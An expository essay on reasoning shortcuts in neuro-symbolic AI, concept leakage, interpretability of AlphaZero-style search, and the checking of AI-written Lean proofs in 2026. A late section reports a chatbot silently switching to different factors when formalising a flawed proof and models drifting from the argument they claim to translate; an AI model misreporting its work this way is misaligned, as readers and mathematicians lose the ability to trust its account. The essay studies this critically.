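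## When a symbol does not mean what its name says

An explanation in terms of named concepts is reliable only if the names are accurate. In the digit program, a person wrote the name "3" into the rule, but the network had to learn from sums alone which images to label "3". This kind of training can attach a name to the wrong thing even when every answer is correct.

A car might follow the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". A network looks at the camera image and sets two concepts, "pedestrian" and "red light", to true or false. It learns from images that people have labelled only with the correct action, "stop" or "go". Suppose it learns to set "red light" to true whenever the image shows a red light or a pedestrian, and never sets "pedestrian" to true. The car still stops every time it should, even though the grounding of "red light", or its link to the world, is wrong.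 This is called a reasoning shortcut.

If someone steps into the road, the car stops and gives "red light" as the reason. This explanation correctly reports that the rule applied the brakes because "red light" was true, but it wrongly describes the road. The variable even passes the test for a checkpoint, because the car drives on when an engineer sets it to false. The test shows that the variable affects the brakes, but not what the variable stands for.

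The error becomes dangerous when the rules change. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens if engineers keep the trained network and add an emergency rule that lets the vehicle proceed if there are no pedestrians on the road. When a pedestrian crosses, the network outputs a red light and no pedestrian, so the vehicle drives on. Nothing is wrong with the new rule or the logic. A mathematical proof would not catch the problem either. An engineer could prove that the original vehicle always stops when "pedestrian" is true, but the network never sets "pedestrian" to true, so the proof would not cover any real pedestrians.

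Some shortcuts do no harm. In one simulated task, an agent has to collect a pickaxe and a gem before going to a door. It can mix up the names of the two objects and still succeed, since it needs both. According to Marconato and colleagues, such swaps do not hurt performance on a single task but can cause trouble when the agent reuses its concepts in new ones. People can ignore shortcuts if they only want correct answers to a familiar kind of question, but not if they want to read the system's reasons.

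A shortcut can also make the concepts meaningless. Marra and colleagues imagine a network that receives images of three digits and the rule that the first two digits add up to the third. If the network is never given the actual sum, it can label every image 0 and still satisfy the rule, because 0 + 0 = 0.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the general problem in a 1990 paper, *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary will find each character explained only by more characters. Harnad concluded that some symbols must get their meaning from outside the system of symbols, and he suggested that neural networks connected to the senses could provide it. The car's network follows this design, but it connects the symbol "red light" to the wrong part of the world.

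### Counting the possible shortcuts

In 2023, Marconato, Teso, Vergari and Passerini worked out how to count the shortcuts in a task before anyone trains a network on it. Let $g$ be the true state of a scene, such as "a pedestrian and no red light". Let $a$ be a map that gives, for each true state, the state that the network reports. The map causes no errors if

$$\text{rule}(a(g)) = \text{rule}(g)\quad\text{for every true state } g \text{ that occurs in training}$$

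One such map is the intended one, which reports every state as it is. All the others are shortcuts.

The driving rule has four possible states. Suppose they all occur in training.

| True state | Correct action | Reports that lead to this action |
|---|---|---|
| neither | go | neither |
| pedestrian only | stop | pedestrian only, red light only, both |
| red light only | stop | pedestrian only, red light only, both |
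| both | stop | pedestrian only, red light only, both |

"Neither" must map to itself, since any other report would stop the car. The other three states can each map to any of the three, which gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps that produce no errors. One is the intended map and the other 26 are shortcuts. The 27 is an original calculation that applies the published formula to this simplified rule. More training images would not reduce the number of shortcuts, because the images already cover every state.

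The number of error-free maps grows quickly as concepts are added. Suppose the car also needs a green light before it may go, and all eight combinations of the three concepts occur. One combination means "go" and the other seven mean "stop". Each of those seven can map to any of the seven, which gives 7⁷, or 823,543, error-free maps.

A designer can reduce the number by restricting what each concept may depend on. Suppose "pedestrian" can depend only on whether there is a pedestrian, and "red light" only on whether there is a red light. When there is neither, both concepts must be false. When there is a pedestrian but no red light, "red light" is still false, so "pedestrian" must be true for the car to stop. By the same reasoning, "red light" must be true when there is a red light but no pedestrian, which leaves only the intended map.

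This result depends on the training images. If every pedestrian in them is crossing at a red light, the car would stop for the light anyway, and two maps remain. In one of them, the network never outputs the pedestrian symbol. A car using that map would pass every test on similar images but fail to stop for a pedestrian crossing where there was no red light.

Reading each input separately also doesn't guarantee that symbols get the right meanings under every rule. Marconato and colleagues describe a task in which a network sees two binary digits and has to decide whether they differ. Sixteen ways of mapping the digits to symbols always give the right answer. If the same network reads each digit on its own, only two of these remain. One is correct, and the other reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. Two digits differ exactly when their opposites differ, so no number of examples can rule out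 the second map.

Addition is less prone to this problem. Two 3s make 6, two 4s make 8, and no two digits have the same double. A network that reads each digit separately and is trained on all the possible sums therefore has to learn the digits correctly, which is why the digit program can learn from sums. With fewer examples, it may learn them incorrectly. If the only training examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, the network could read the 4 as a 3, the 5 as a 6, the 3 as a 1 and the 2 as a 4. Including 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 in the training examples removes the ambiguity, because the 5 then has to be a 5, which determines the 4 and the 3, and the 3 determines the 2.

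The formula assumes that the image determines the true state, that each state has one correct answer, and that each map always assigns the same state to the same scene. A real network can instead split its probability between states, for example by giving one half each to "pedestrian only" and "red light only". In DeepProbLog and similar probabilistic systems, every such split that produces no errors is a mixture of maps that the formula counts, so if the formula gives no shortcuts, there are none that split probability either.

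The count shows how many shortcuts are possible, but not how likely training is to end in one. Marconato and colleagues concede that it is hard to gauge how often this happens in real applications, but they list many experiments in which hybrids trained in the standard way learned shortcuts.

### Looking for shortcuts

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench, a collection of tasks known to allow shortcuts. The tasks include arithmetic with handwritten digits, logical puzzles about coloured shapes, and driving. Most come with a generator for new test cases, such as unfamiliar combinations of concepts, on which a wrong grounding is more likely to produce a wrong answer.

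The most realistic task, BDD-OIA, uses dashcam images. The system has to use about 20 concepts, such as the colour of the traffic lights and the presence of pedestrians, to work out which of four actions the car may take: go, stop, turn left or turn right. The full set of traffic rules, like the simplified rule above, is ambiguous even if the training images contain every combination of concepts.

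The collection includes a program, countrss, that counts shortcuts automatically. It writes the conditions on the map as a logical formula, where each solution is one map, and estimates the number of solutions. An exact count is usually infeasible because the number of possible maps grows doubly exponentially with the number of concepts. The program also assumes that the network reads the concepts separately, because otherwise the formula would be far too large for current solvers.

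Often a designer needs to know only whether there are any shortcuts. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat this as a puzzle in which the rules are the clues and a unique solution means there are no shortcuts. In their first example, a network has to give the names 0, 1, 2 and 3 to images of these four digits, using each name once. The names it gives to the images of 0 and 3 must add up to 3, and so must the names it gives to the images of 1 and 2. Eight mappings fit these clues, because the network can swap the names within either pair and exchange one pair for the other. If a person labels the image of 0, two mappings remain, and if they also label the image of 1, only the correct mapping is left.

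Takemura and colleagues show that checking for shortcuts by swapping names two at a time, as with pedestrians and red lights, can miss some. Suppose there are three images, of 0, 1 and 2, and the only clue is that each digit is the successor of the one before, with 0 coming after 2. Reading the images as 1, 2, 0 or as 2, 0, 1 fits the clue as well as the correct reading does. But swapping any two names violates the clue, so a check of swaps alone would miss both shortcuts.

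They also prove that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. One wrong mapping is enough to prove that a shortcut exists, but to prove that none exists, a program may have to rule out an enormous number of mappings, and no known method is always fast. Finding the smallest set of extra labels or facts that would remove all the shortcuts is NP-hard, so it has no known fast method either. Their repair procedure adds one label at a time until only the intended mapping is left. It always succeeds if it has enough time, but it may use more labels than necessary.

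The simplest way to check a trained network is to compare its concepts with the correct ones on images that people have labelled. Besides accuracy, Bortolotti and colleagues measure concept collapse, the proportion of the available concept values that the network never uses. A network that sorts all ten digits into three values has a collapse of 0.7. A collapse of 0 does not prove that the concepts are right, since a network that swaps the digits 0 and 1 can still use all ten values. Without labels, an engineer can train several networks from different starting points and compare their concepts. If the networks give the same answers but assign different concepts, they cannot all have the right grounding. Matching concepts do not prove that the grounding is right, because the networks may all have learned the same shortcut.

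### What the remedies cost

Marconato and colleagues compare ten ways of preventing shortcuts. They conclude that the most effective ones need expensive labels, while the cheap ones are unreliable. The main options are these:

| Remedy | Cost | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Label the concepts in the training images | A great deal of annotation | A flexible network can still get unlabelled combinations wrong |
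| Label a few typical examples of each concept | Little annotation | Works only if images of the same concept resemble one another to the network |
| Add rules that tell the concepts apart | Expert knowledge | Not possible for every task: nobody can add to the rule of addition without changing it |
| Train on several tasks with the same concepts | Correct answers for every task | Some combinations of tasks still allow shortcuts |
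| Train the network to redraw the image from its concepts | A second network and more computation | Prevents merged concepts but not swapped ones; very difficult for street scenes |
| Favour a varied use of the concepts | Almost nothing | No guarantee that the names are right |
| Read each object separately | A way of finding the objects first | Needs outlines of the objects, which may be missing or inaccurate |

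An extra rule for the car could be that red and green lights never appear together. A network that labels pedestrians as red lights would then break the rule whenever someone walked in front of the car at a green light. The rule helps only if the training images include such scenes.

Adding a task does not always rule out unintended readings. Suppose the network that sees only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 also has to say whether the first digit is greater than the second. It can read the 4 as a 3, the 5 as a 6, the 3 as a 4 and the 2 as a 1, and still get every answer right. Marconato and colleagues recommend asking for the product instead of the comparison, and claim that only the intended reading then gives the right answers. They are mistaken, because the order of the digits affects neither the sum nor the product, so a network that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 also gets both right. Asking for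 the sum, the product and the comparison together does leave only the intended reading. Since experts overlooked a shortcut in an example with four digits, designers of traffic rules should probably not rely on inspection to find shortcuts.

The most encouraging results come from labelling a few typical examples. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use a network that turns each image into a list of numbers, or a point in space. The labelled examples of a concept are points too, and their average is the concept's prototype. The closer a new image lies to a prototype, the more probable the concept:

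$$p(c) = \frac{e^{-d_c^2}}{\sum_{k} e^{-d_k^2}}$$

Here $d_c$ is the distance from the image to the prototype of concept $c$, and the sum runs over all candidate concepts. If "3" and "8" are the only candidates, and the squared distances to their prototypes are 1 and 3, the probability of a 3 is 0.88. The rules still train the network on unlabelled images, but each adjustment now also depends on how close the image is to the prototypes.

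Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested this on three tasks from rsbench. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the system adds two digits, but each training pair contains only even digits or only odd ones, which leaves room for many shortcuts. In Kand-Logic, the system decides whether pictures of coloured shapes follow the same pattern. The third task, BDD-OIA, is the driving task. They labelled one image per concept for the first two tasks and 126 images for the driving task. The table gives their results for DeepProbLog as F1 scores, which are high only if the network finds most instances of a concept and is seldom wrong when it reports one.

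| Task | No concept labels | Ordinary network, pretrained on the labelled images | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 4% | 55% | 96% |
| Kand-Logic | 25% | 91% | 94% |
| BDD-OIA | 8% | 5% | 16% |

On the digits, the prototypes make a very large difference. On the coloured shapes, ordinary pretraining with the same labels and altered copies of the images does nearly as well, so most of the improvement there comes from the labels. The driving results are much less impressive. The score doubles, but the gain of 8 points is smaller than the spread of the results, which was 13 to 15 points in either direction. Concept collapse fell more clearly, from 0.82 to 0.35, which means the network was using many more of its concepts. It was still usually wrong about them, so anyone who read its reasons for stopping would be badly misinformed.

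The method also depends on having an example of every concept. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia left out the labels for one concept in Kand-Logic, the score fell from 94% to 65%, and without labels for two it fell to 42%.

Three older remedies did badly on their own in the same study. On MNIST-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog scored 7% when its network had to redraw the image, 1% when training favoured a varied use of concepts, and 1% when people labelled every 4 and every 9 but no other digits. All three together raised the score to 98%. A network trained with semantic loss scored only 35% with the same combination, but 98% with prototypes. A combination of remedies that works in one system therefore may not work in another.

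If some shortcuts remain, the system can still warn people about them. Ordinary hybrids tend to be very confident about wrong concepts, so Marconato and colleagues describe a technique named bears, which trains 5 to 10 networks and pushes them to differ on the concepts while getting the answers right. One network might classify pedestrians as red lights while another does the opposite. Averaging their predictions gives low confidence for both concepts but high confidence for green lights, on which all the networks agree. This shows people which concepts to distrust and which to label first.

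Making one network less confident doesn't have the same effect as averaging two. Suppose a pedestrian is crossing and there is no red light. The average of the two networks gives a probability of one half to "pedestrian only" and one half to "red light only", so the car certainly stops. A single network that treats the two concepts as independent could represent the same doubt only by giving each a probability of one half. "Neither" would then have a probability of one quarter, so the car might drive on. Many hybrids assume independence because it makes the calculations faster.

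Someone could also rename each concept after training, based on what it responds to. This works if the network has only shuffled the names, but not if it has merged two concepts, because a variable that is true for both pedestrians and red lights doesn't distinguish between them.

### Concepts from pretrained models

Foundation models, which are large models trained on huge numbers of captioned images, might make this labelling unnecessary. In the August 2026 revision of their overview, Marconato and colleagues think it plausible that these models can supply good concepts in some domains. Matching captions to pictures resembles both concept labelling and training on many tasks at once, and a model could hardly do it without distinguishing basic properties such as colour and shape.

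However, the studies that Marconato and colleagues review give reasons for caution. In work from 2025, models that combine vision and language sometimes failed to identify basic visual concepts. In another 2025 study, Stein and colleagues asked language models to invent both the concepts and a program for solving a task. The answers were often correct, yet some of the concepts had little connection to the input. This looks very much like a reasoning shortcut, but the formula for counting shortcuts does not apply because nobody fixed the rules in advance. Marconato and colleagues ran no tests of their own and leave open whether foundation models have shortcuts in the strict sense. Newer models may well recognise concepts more reliably than those of 2025, but better recognition does not make a rule less ambiguous, and the concepts still need checking against labelled images.

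### Concept leakage

Concept bottleneck models avoid many shortcuts because people label the concepts directly. But most of them also learn the second stage, which turns the concepts into an answer, and this stage can learn the wrong rule even when the concepts are accurate. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a model that has to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd. Trained only on even–even, odd–odd and odd–even pairs, the model answers all of these correctly but outputs −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one. A second stage could produce this result by counting odd as 1 and even as 0 and subtracting the second digit from the first. According to the same overview, labelling the concepts does not reliably prevent such errors, which can vastly outnumber the shortcuts possible with a fixed rule.

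Concept leakage is harder to notice because the concepts and the answers may all look right. It happens when a concept's numerical value carries information that is not part of the concept's meaning. Suppose a car has a single concept, "red light", and a learned second stage that chooses between going, braking gently and braking hard. The right choice at a red light depends on how far away it is, but the car has no concept for distance. If both stages train together, the network can learn to output 0.80 for a distant red light and 0.95 for a near one, and the second stage can learn to brake gently at 0.80 and hard at 0.95. Both values count as "true", so the concept appears accurate. An engineer who reads 0.95 will take it for confidence that the light is red, when it means that the light is close.

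Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. If the engineer sees that a distant light is definitely red and corrects the value from 0.80 to 1, she makes the driving worse, because the car then brakes hard.

One way to measure leakage is to replace every value with a plain 0 or 1, retrain the second stage and see how much accuracy is lost. If half of the red lights are near, the car's choices at red lights go from 100% correct to 50%, since it can no longer tell which kind of braking is needed. Another way is to calculate how much information the value gives about the answer when the true concept is already known:

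$$\text{leakage} = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid c, \hat{c})$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer, $c$ is the true concept, $\hat{c}$ is the network's value for it, and $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits. An image with a red light leaves one bit of uncertainty about how to brake. The network's value removes all of it, so the leakage is one bit.

Neither measure is perfect, because a value between 0 and 1 can also reflect uncertainty about the input. If fog makes it unclear whether a light is red, a value of 0.6 could sensibly lead to gentle braking. Rounding it to 1 discards this uncertainty along with any leaked information, so leakage may not account for all of the lost accuracy.

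How much accuracy a system loses by using strictly discrete concepts depends mainly on how complete the list of concepts is. With $k$ yes-or-no concepts, the second stage can receive at most $2^k$ different reports. The car with one concept has two possible reports, which is too few for three actions. If the designer adds the concept "near the junction", there are four possible reports, and the car can choose correctly every time without leakage. A complete list is harder to write for X-rays, because a network may pick up useful signs that no radiologist has named. Forbidding leakage then makes the system less accurate, because it can't use those signs, but people can take its explanations at face value.

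A designer can also leave the network's output unchanged and prevent the second stage from using leaked information by training that stage on the correct labels. These are all 0 or 1, so the second stage never learns to treat 0.80 and 0.95 as different signals. A hand-written rule has the same advantage. But if the list of concepts is incomplete, a fixed rule can lead the network to make false reports. Suppose some training images show a fallen tree blocking the road, and the correct action is to stop. The rule covers only pedestrians and red lights, so the network can get these images right only by reporting a pedestrian or a red light that isn't there.

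## Networks that guide a symbolic search or proof

A network that reads camera images can attach its symbols to the wrong things. Board games avoid this problem because the rules of chess define what "rook on e4" means, and the program receives the position as exact symbols. Ordinary code can list every legal move. But a typical position has about 30, so three moves by each side can be played in hundreds of millions of ways, and the program needs a way to choose which ones to explore. AlphaGo and its successors use a network for this.

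### Two numbers that steer the search

AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) only by playing against itself. *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm that Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018) reported that AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, a leading conventional program. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million.

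AlphaZero builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. In each round it starts from the current position and follows moves through the tree until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network takes this position and returns an estimate of who is winning and a probability for each legal move. The program then uses the estimate to update the average estimate for every move along the path. In a match, once the search ends, it plays the move it has searched most often.

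At each fork in the tree, the program follows the move with the highest score:

$$\text{score} = Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N}$$

$Q$ is the average estimate from earlier searches of the move, and $P$ is the probability the network initially assigned to it. $N$ counts the searches of this move, $N_{\text{total}}$ counts the searches of all moves at the fork, and $c$ sets the weight of the second term.

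Suppose $c$ is 1 and the program has searched each of two moves 10 times. Move A has a $Q$ of 0.50 and a $P$ of 0.1, while move B has a $Q$ of 0.45 and a $P$ of 0.6. The square root of 20, divided by 11, is about 0.41. A scores 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.54, and B scores 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.41 = 0.69. The program searches B, although A has the higher average so far. B's bonus shrinks each time the program searches it, but if neither average changes, the program will search B 26 times in a row before it returns to A.

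Anyone can check this arithmetic, and it faithfully explains why the program looked at B next, but not why $P$ is 0.6 for B and only 0.1 for A. If an engineer changes B's $P$ from 0.6 to 0.1, B's score drops to 0.49 and the program searches A instead. $P$ therefore passes half of the test for a checkpoint, because altering it changes what the program does next, but by reading it she learns only how strongly the network favours the move. $Q$ is not much more informative, since it is an average of the network's own estimates.

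The exception is a line of play that reaches the end of the game, where the rules determine the result. If a program finds a forced checkmate in three moves, its search tree contains a reply to every defence, so a patient player can verify the win without trusting the network. In most positions, the branches stop long before the end of the game, at a network estimate such as 0.45.

The record of AlphaGo's search only partly explains its most famous move, the 37th in its second game against Lee. According to Wired, the network put the chance of a human playing this move at about one in 10,000, but AlphaGo chose it anyway after searching further ahead. That choice depended on other estimates by AlphaGo's networks, about the positions that would follow, and the record gives no reasons for those estimates.

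### How chess programs lost their readable parts

Both the search and the evaluation of positions used to be readable in conventional chess programs. Stockfish scored positions with a formula that programmers had written by hand, which included a set value for each pawn, a bonus for a rook on an open file and a penalty for an exposed king. A reader could work out why a position scored better for White by looking up these terms and adding them together.

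In September 2020, version 12 of Stockfish added a small trained network to judge most positions. The first such networks learned largely from Stockfish's own evaluations, yet the developers reported that, against the old version, the new one typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost. They kept the older evaluation formula for lopsided positions until they removed it in version 16.1, in February 2024. Stockfish's search is still explicit code, but it examines tens of millions of positions a second, too many for anyone to follow.

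A program can also play without searching. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained a network with 270 million parameters on 10 million chess games. Stockfish, a chess program that uses search, had labelled the moves in these games with their chances of winning. To play, the network estimates the chance of winning for each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate. It reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster strength, in fast online games against people on Lichess, but only about 2300 against other programs. The network learned from the results of Stockfish's search but does no explicit search itself.

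Such a network may still look ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, with its search switched off. In positions chosen to require foresight, they could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy from the network's activations alone. If this is typical, removing the explicit search moves some of the look-ahead into the network, where it is hard to read. The strongest chess programs still use search, but the history of computer chess gives little support to the idea that performance depends on keeping a program's parts readable.

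### What people recovered from AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for familiar chess ideas inside AlphaZero in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. One of them was Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion. For many positions they computed the value $c$ of a human concept, such as king safety, and recorded the activations $z$ of one layer of the network. They then looked for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that would predict the concept from the activations:

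$$c \approx w\cdot z + b$$

If the prediction also works on new positions, the layer contains information about the concept in a simple form. Many of the concepts came from the hand-written formula that Stockfish 8 used to judge positions, so a readable formula that programmers had discarded became useful again for interpreting the network.

The team repeated this for each layer and for copies of the network saved at different points in a million steps of training. Many human concepts became predictable, most of them within the first tens of thousands of steps. The network's implicit piece values also approached those beginners learn, about 3 pawns for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Kramnik compared the play of copies saved after 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps. He judged that the earliest differences were in how well they evaluated material, followed by king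 safety and then whether attacks would succeed.

A successful prediction shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it to choose moves. The method also finds only concepts that someone has already defined, so it misses anything AlphaZero has learned that people don't yet know.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied that remainder in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They compared AlphaZero's activations along the continuations it chose with those along worse ones it rejected, and looked for directions that separated the two. They treated each direction as a candidate concept and kept it only if a weaker copy of the network played better after training on examples of it, and if it was hard to express in terms of the patterns in human games.

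Then they tried to teach the surviving concepts to four top grandmasters. Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to other puzzles that illustrated the same concepts, and then solved a new set. Their scores rose from 0 to 42%, from 33 to 58%, from 25 to 42% and from 38 to 44%. These gains are remarkable because few people know more about chess. But the sets were small, so the last improvement amounts to about one more puzzle, and without a control group we can't tell how much the grandmasters would have gained from practice alone. They also learned from examples, as the network had, and not from a written rule, so a person can apparently learn an idea from a network without anyone putting it into readable form.

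### From moves to proof steps

Networks can guide a symbolic search in mathematics in the same way, but a finished proof doesn't depend on the network's judgements, as a chess program's reasons for a move do unless its search reaches the end of the game.

*Solving Olympiad Geometry without Human Demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, DeepMind's AlphaGeometry. A symbolic engine derives everything it can from the facts of a problem. If this does not produce a proof, a language model adds a point or line, and the engine runs again. Suppose a triangle has equal sides AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The model adds D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three matching sides, so they are congruent, and the angles at B and C are equal.

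AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, whereas its symbolic engine alone solved 14. The proof doesn't show why the model suggested D, but readers don't need to know that to tell whether the angles are equal. Readers can also learn more from a proof than its maker set out to show. AlphaGeometry's proof for a 2004 olympiad problem never used the condition that a certain point was a midpoint, so it established a more general theorem than the one in the problem.

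DeepMind's AlphaProof extended this approach beyond geometry by searching for proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. In its search tree, a position is a list of statements still to prove, and a move is a command such as "argue by induction on n". The search resembles AlphaZero's. A network proposes commands and estimates how close the proof is to completion. In July 2024, AlphaProof and a new version of AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems at that year's olympiad and scored 28 out of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand.

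The core of Lean is a fairly small program that tests every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. It treats steps from a mathematician, a network and a random guess in exactly the same way. This makes proof the best case for a hybrid system. A car with an opaque network and a perfect braking rule can still miss a red light, but if Lean accepts a proof, no defect in the network can make the theorem false. (Lean's core could have a bug, but many people have examined it, and independent programs can check its verdicts.)

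Models can write good proofs without a checker. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal, on olympiad proofs written in ordinary English. Human judges could read those proofs but could hardly keep up with what models produced the following year.

### What the checker certified in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems, each open for at least ten years. Quartz described a 249-page manuscript with Lean files that left no step unproved. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people worked with the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, complained that something massive happened every time he was ready to write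 about the subject, with a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem one week and OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem the next.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Whether their solutions can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced on 8 September that an unreleased model had found a solution that breaks down, and supplied a Lean proof with the paper.

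On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts from the same model and claimed that they solved at least 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had posed. Only 127 of these had Lean proofs at that point, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) later reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version.

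The rest needed human readers, and problems appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but also expected some errors, possibly serious, and was most worried about the proofs without Lean versions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

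Checking a proof with other language models is a weaker safeguard than checking it in Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes how OSVerify, a checking tool that runs on such models, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. OpenAI's internal review had missed the mistakes. Experts confirmed them, although the main conclusions still held after revision. In another case, leading models checked a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, twelve times and found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found an error that affected three places. These examples presumably show the tool at its best. Still, a proof that has passed a dozen such checks may contain an error, and nobody knows how many errors OSVerify itself misses.

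### Whether the formal statement is the right one

A Lean certificate applies only to the statement in the Lean file, which a person or a model has to write. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone writes the Lean version and forgets "greater than 2", a program can easily refute it, since 2 is not the sum of two primes. Lean will correctly certify the refutation, but Goldbach's conjecture will still be open. The checker cannot detect the omission because it has no access to what the writer meant. Similarly, if a concept in a driving system is wrongly grounded, the system's reasoning can be valid but about the wrong thing.

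Such slips are common even among careful people. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), a team wrote Lean versions of 50 theorems from a leading journal by hand and reviewed them. The team then ran three audits with language models, which found mistakes in 11 of the 50. For another 7, the journal paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The team corrected everything the audits had found and knows of no further errors. A larger collection, FormalConjectures, held 3,604 statements in October 2026, and its maintainers had accepted 511 corrections to statements that did not match their originals.

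These numbers are for statements, which are usually short. Someone who knows the field can compare a famous conjecture with its Lean version if she also checks the definitions it relies on. A proof can be hundreds of pages long, and comparing it with its Lean version means checking whether the two arguments are the same.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show with a school-level example how the two can come apart. The theorem says that

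$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad\text{whenever } x \ge -1$$

They gave a chatbot a wrong proof, which factors the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and relies on neither factor ever being negative. At $x = 0$ this product is −1, but the original expression is 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot switched to the correct factors, $(x+1)(x-1)^2$, without saying so, and returned a proof that Lean accepted. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the written proof is still wrong.

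They found mismatches of this kind in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper bounds the solution of an equation using the derivatives of another function. To bound $m$ derivatives of the solution, the paper uses $m+4$ derivatives of that function, while the closest Lean theorems use $m+5$ and therefore prove less. Elsewhere, the paper limits the effect of pressure with a bound that depends on one measure of the flow. The bound in the Lean version also depends on a second measure and has a different proof.

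Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean proof doesn't verify the written one, not that the written one is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs. Two proofs would strengthen the case for the theorem, but the paper would then be an unfaithful explanation of the proof that Lean checked, just as a rule can reach the same answers as a network by a different method.

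A model that translates a proof into Lean can drift from the original because it keeps revising its version until Lean accepts it, and nothing rewards it for staying close to the original. If the original contains an error, the model has to depart from it to succeed. Translating the Lean proof back into English does not help much, because someone then has to check that translation too. Bastounis and colleagues argue that faithful translation is in general harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem that no program can solve. This claim concerns the worst case, so experts can still compare particular passages. Bastounis and colleagues did so with a chatbot's help and found it delicate and very slow.

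### Reading a proof that no person wrote

Even if the translation were faithful, people might not be able to understand the proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a number theorist and prominent user of Lean, looked through 30 of the October manuscripts in his own area. According to Infobae, he found seven of them relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut was overwhelmed just going through the abstracts, which fill about 40 pages.

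Opinions of the writing varied. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the ones he looked at were better at citing other people's work. A colleague of Monash University's Melissa Lee couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. Infobae collected these reactions from other publications. They come from a few people in the first weeks, and better exposition might change them. But Lee's colleague presumably knew the problem well, so a lack of background probably doesn't fully explain his difficulty.

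The Lean files are no easier to read, because they are long and full of routine detail. Still, every term in them has an exact definition and every step follows from earlier ones, which isn't true of a network's weights. Karagila (2026), in *Blog posts from 2026*, writes that he has not read the Lean proof that accompanied an OpenAI preprint on the Partition Principle, a question in set theory, and does not intend to. Some of his readers took this as a reason to disregard his criticism. That is reasonable if the question is whether the theorem is true, since Lean can check that more reliably than he can, but not if the question is what anyone has learned from the proof.

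A mathematician who understands a proof can say which assumption it depends on, predict what will happen if that assumption changes, and use the method on another problem. Mathematicians usually pick up these abilities while looking for the proof. The mathematician Terence Tao, in remarks reported by The Decoder, argues that AI can go efficiently from a hypothesis to a result but lose such side effects, including the story of how the result was found. A contributor to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) made a similar point about machine proofs that are correct and pass every test but lack the "penumbra" of insight that human work produces.

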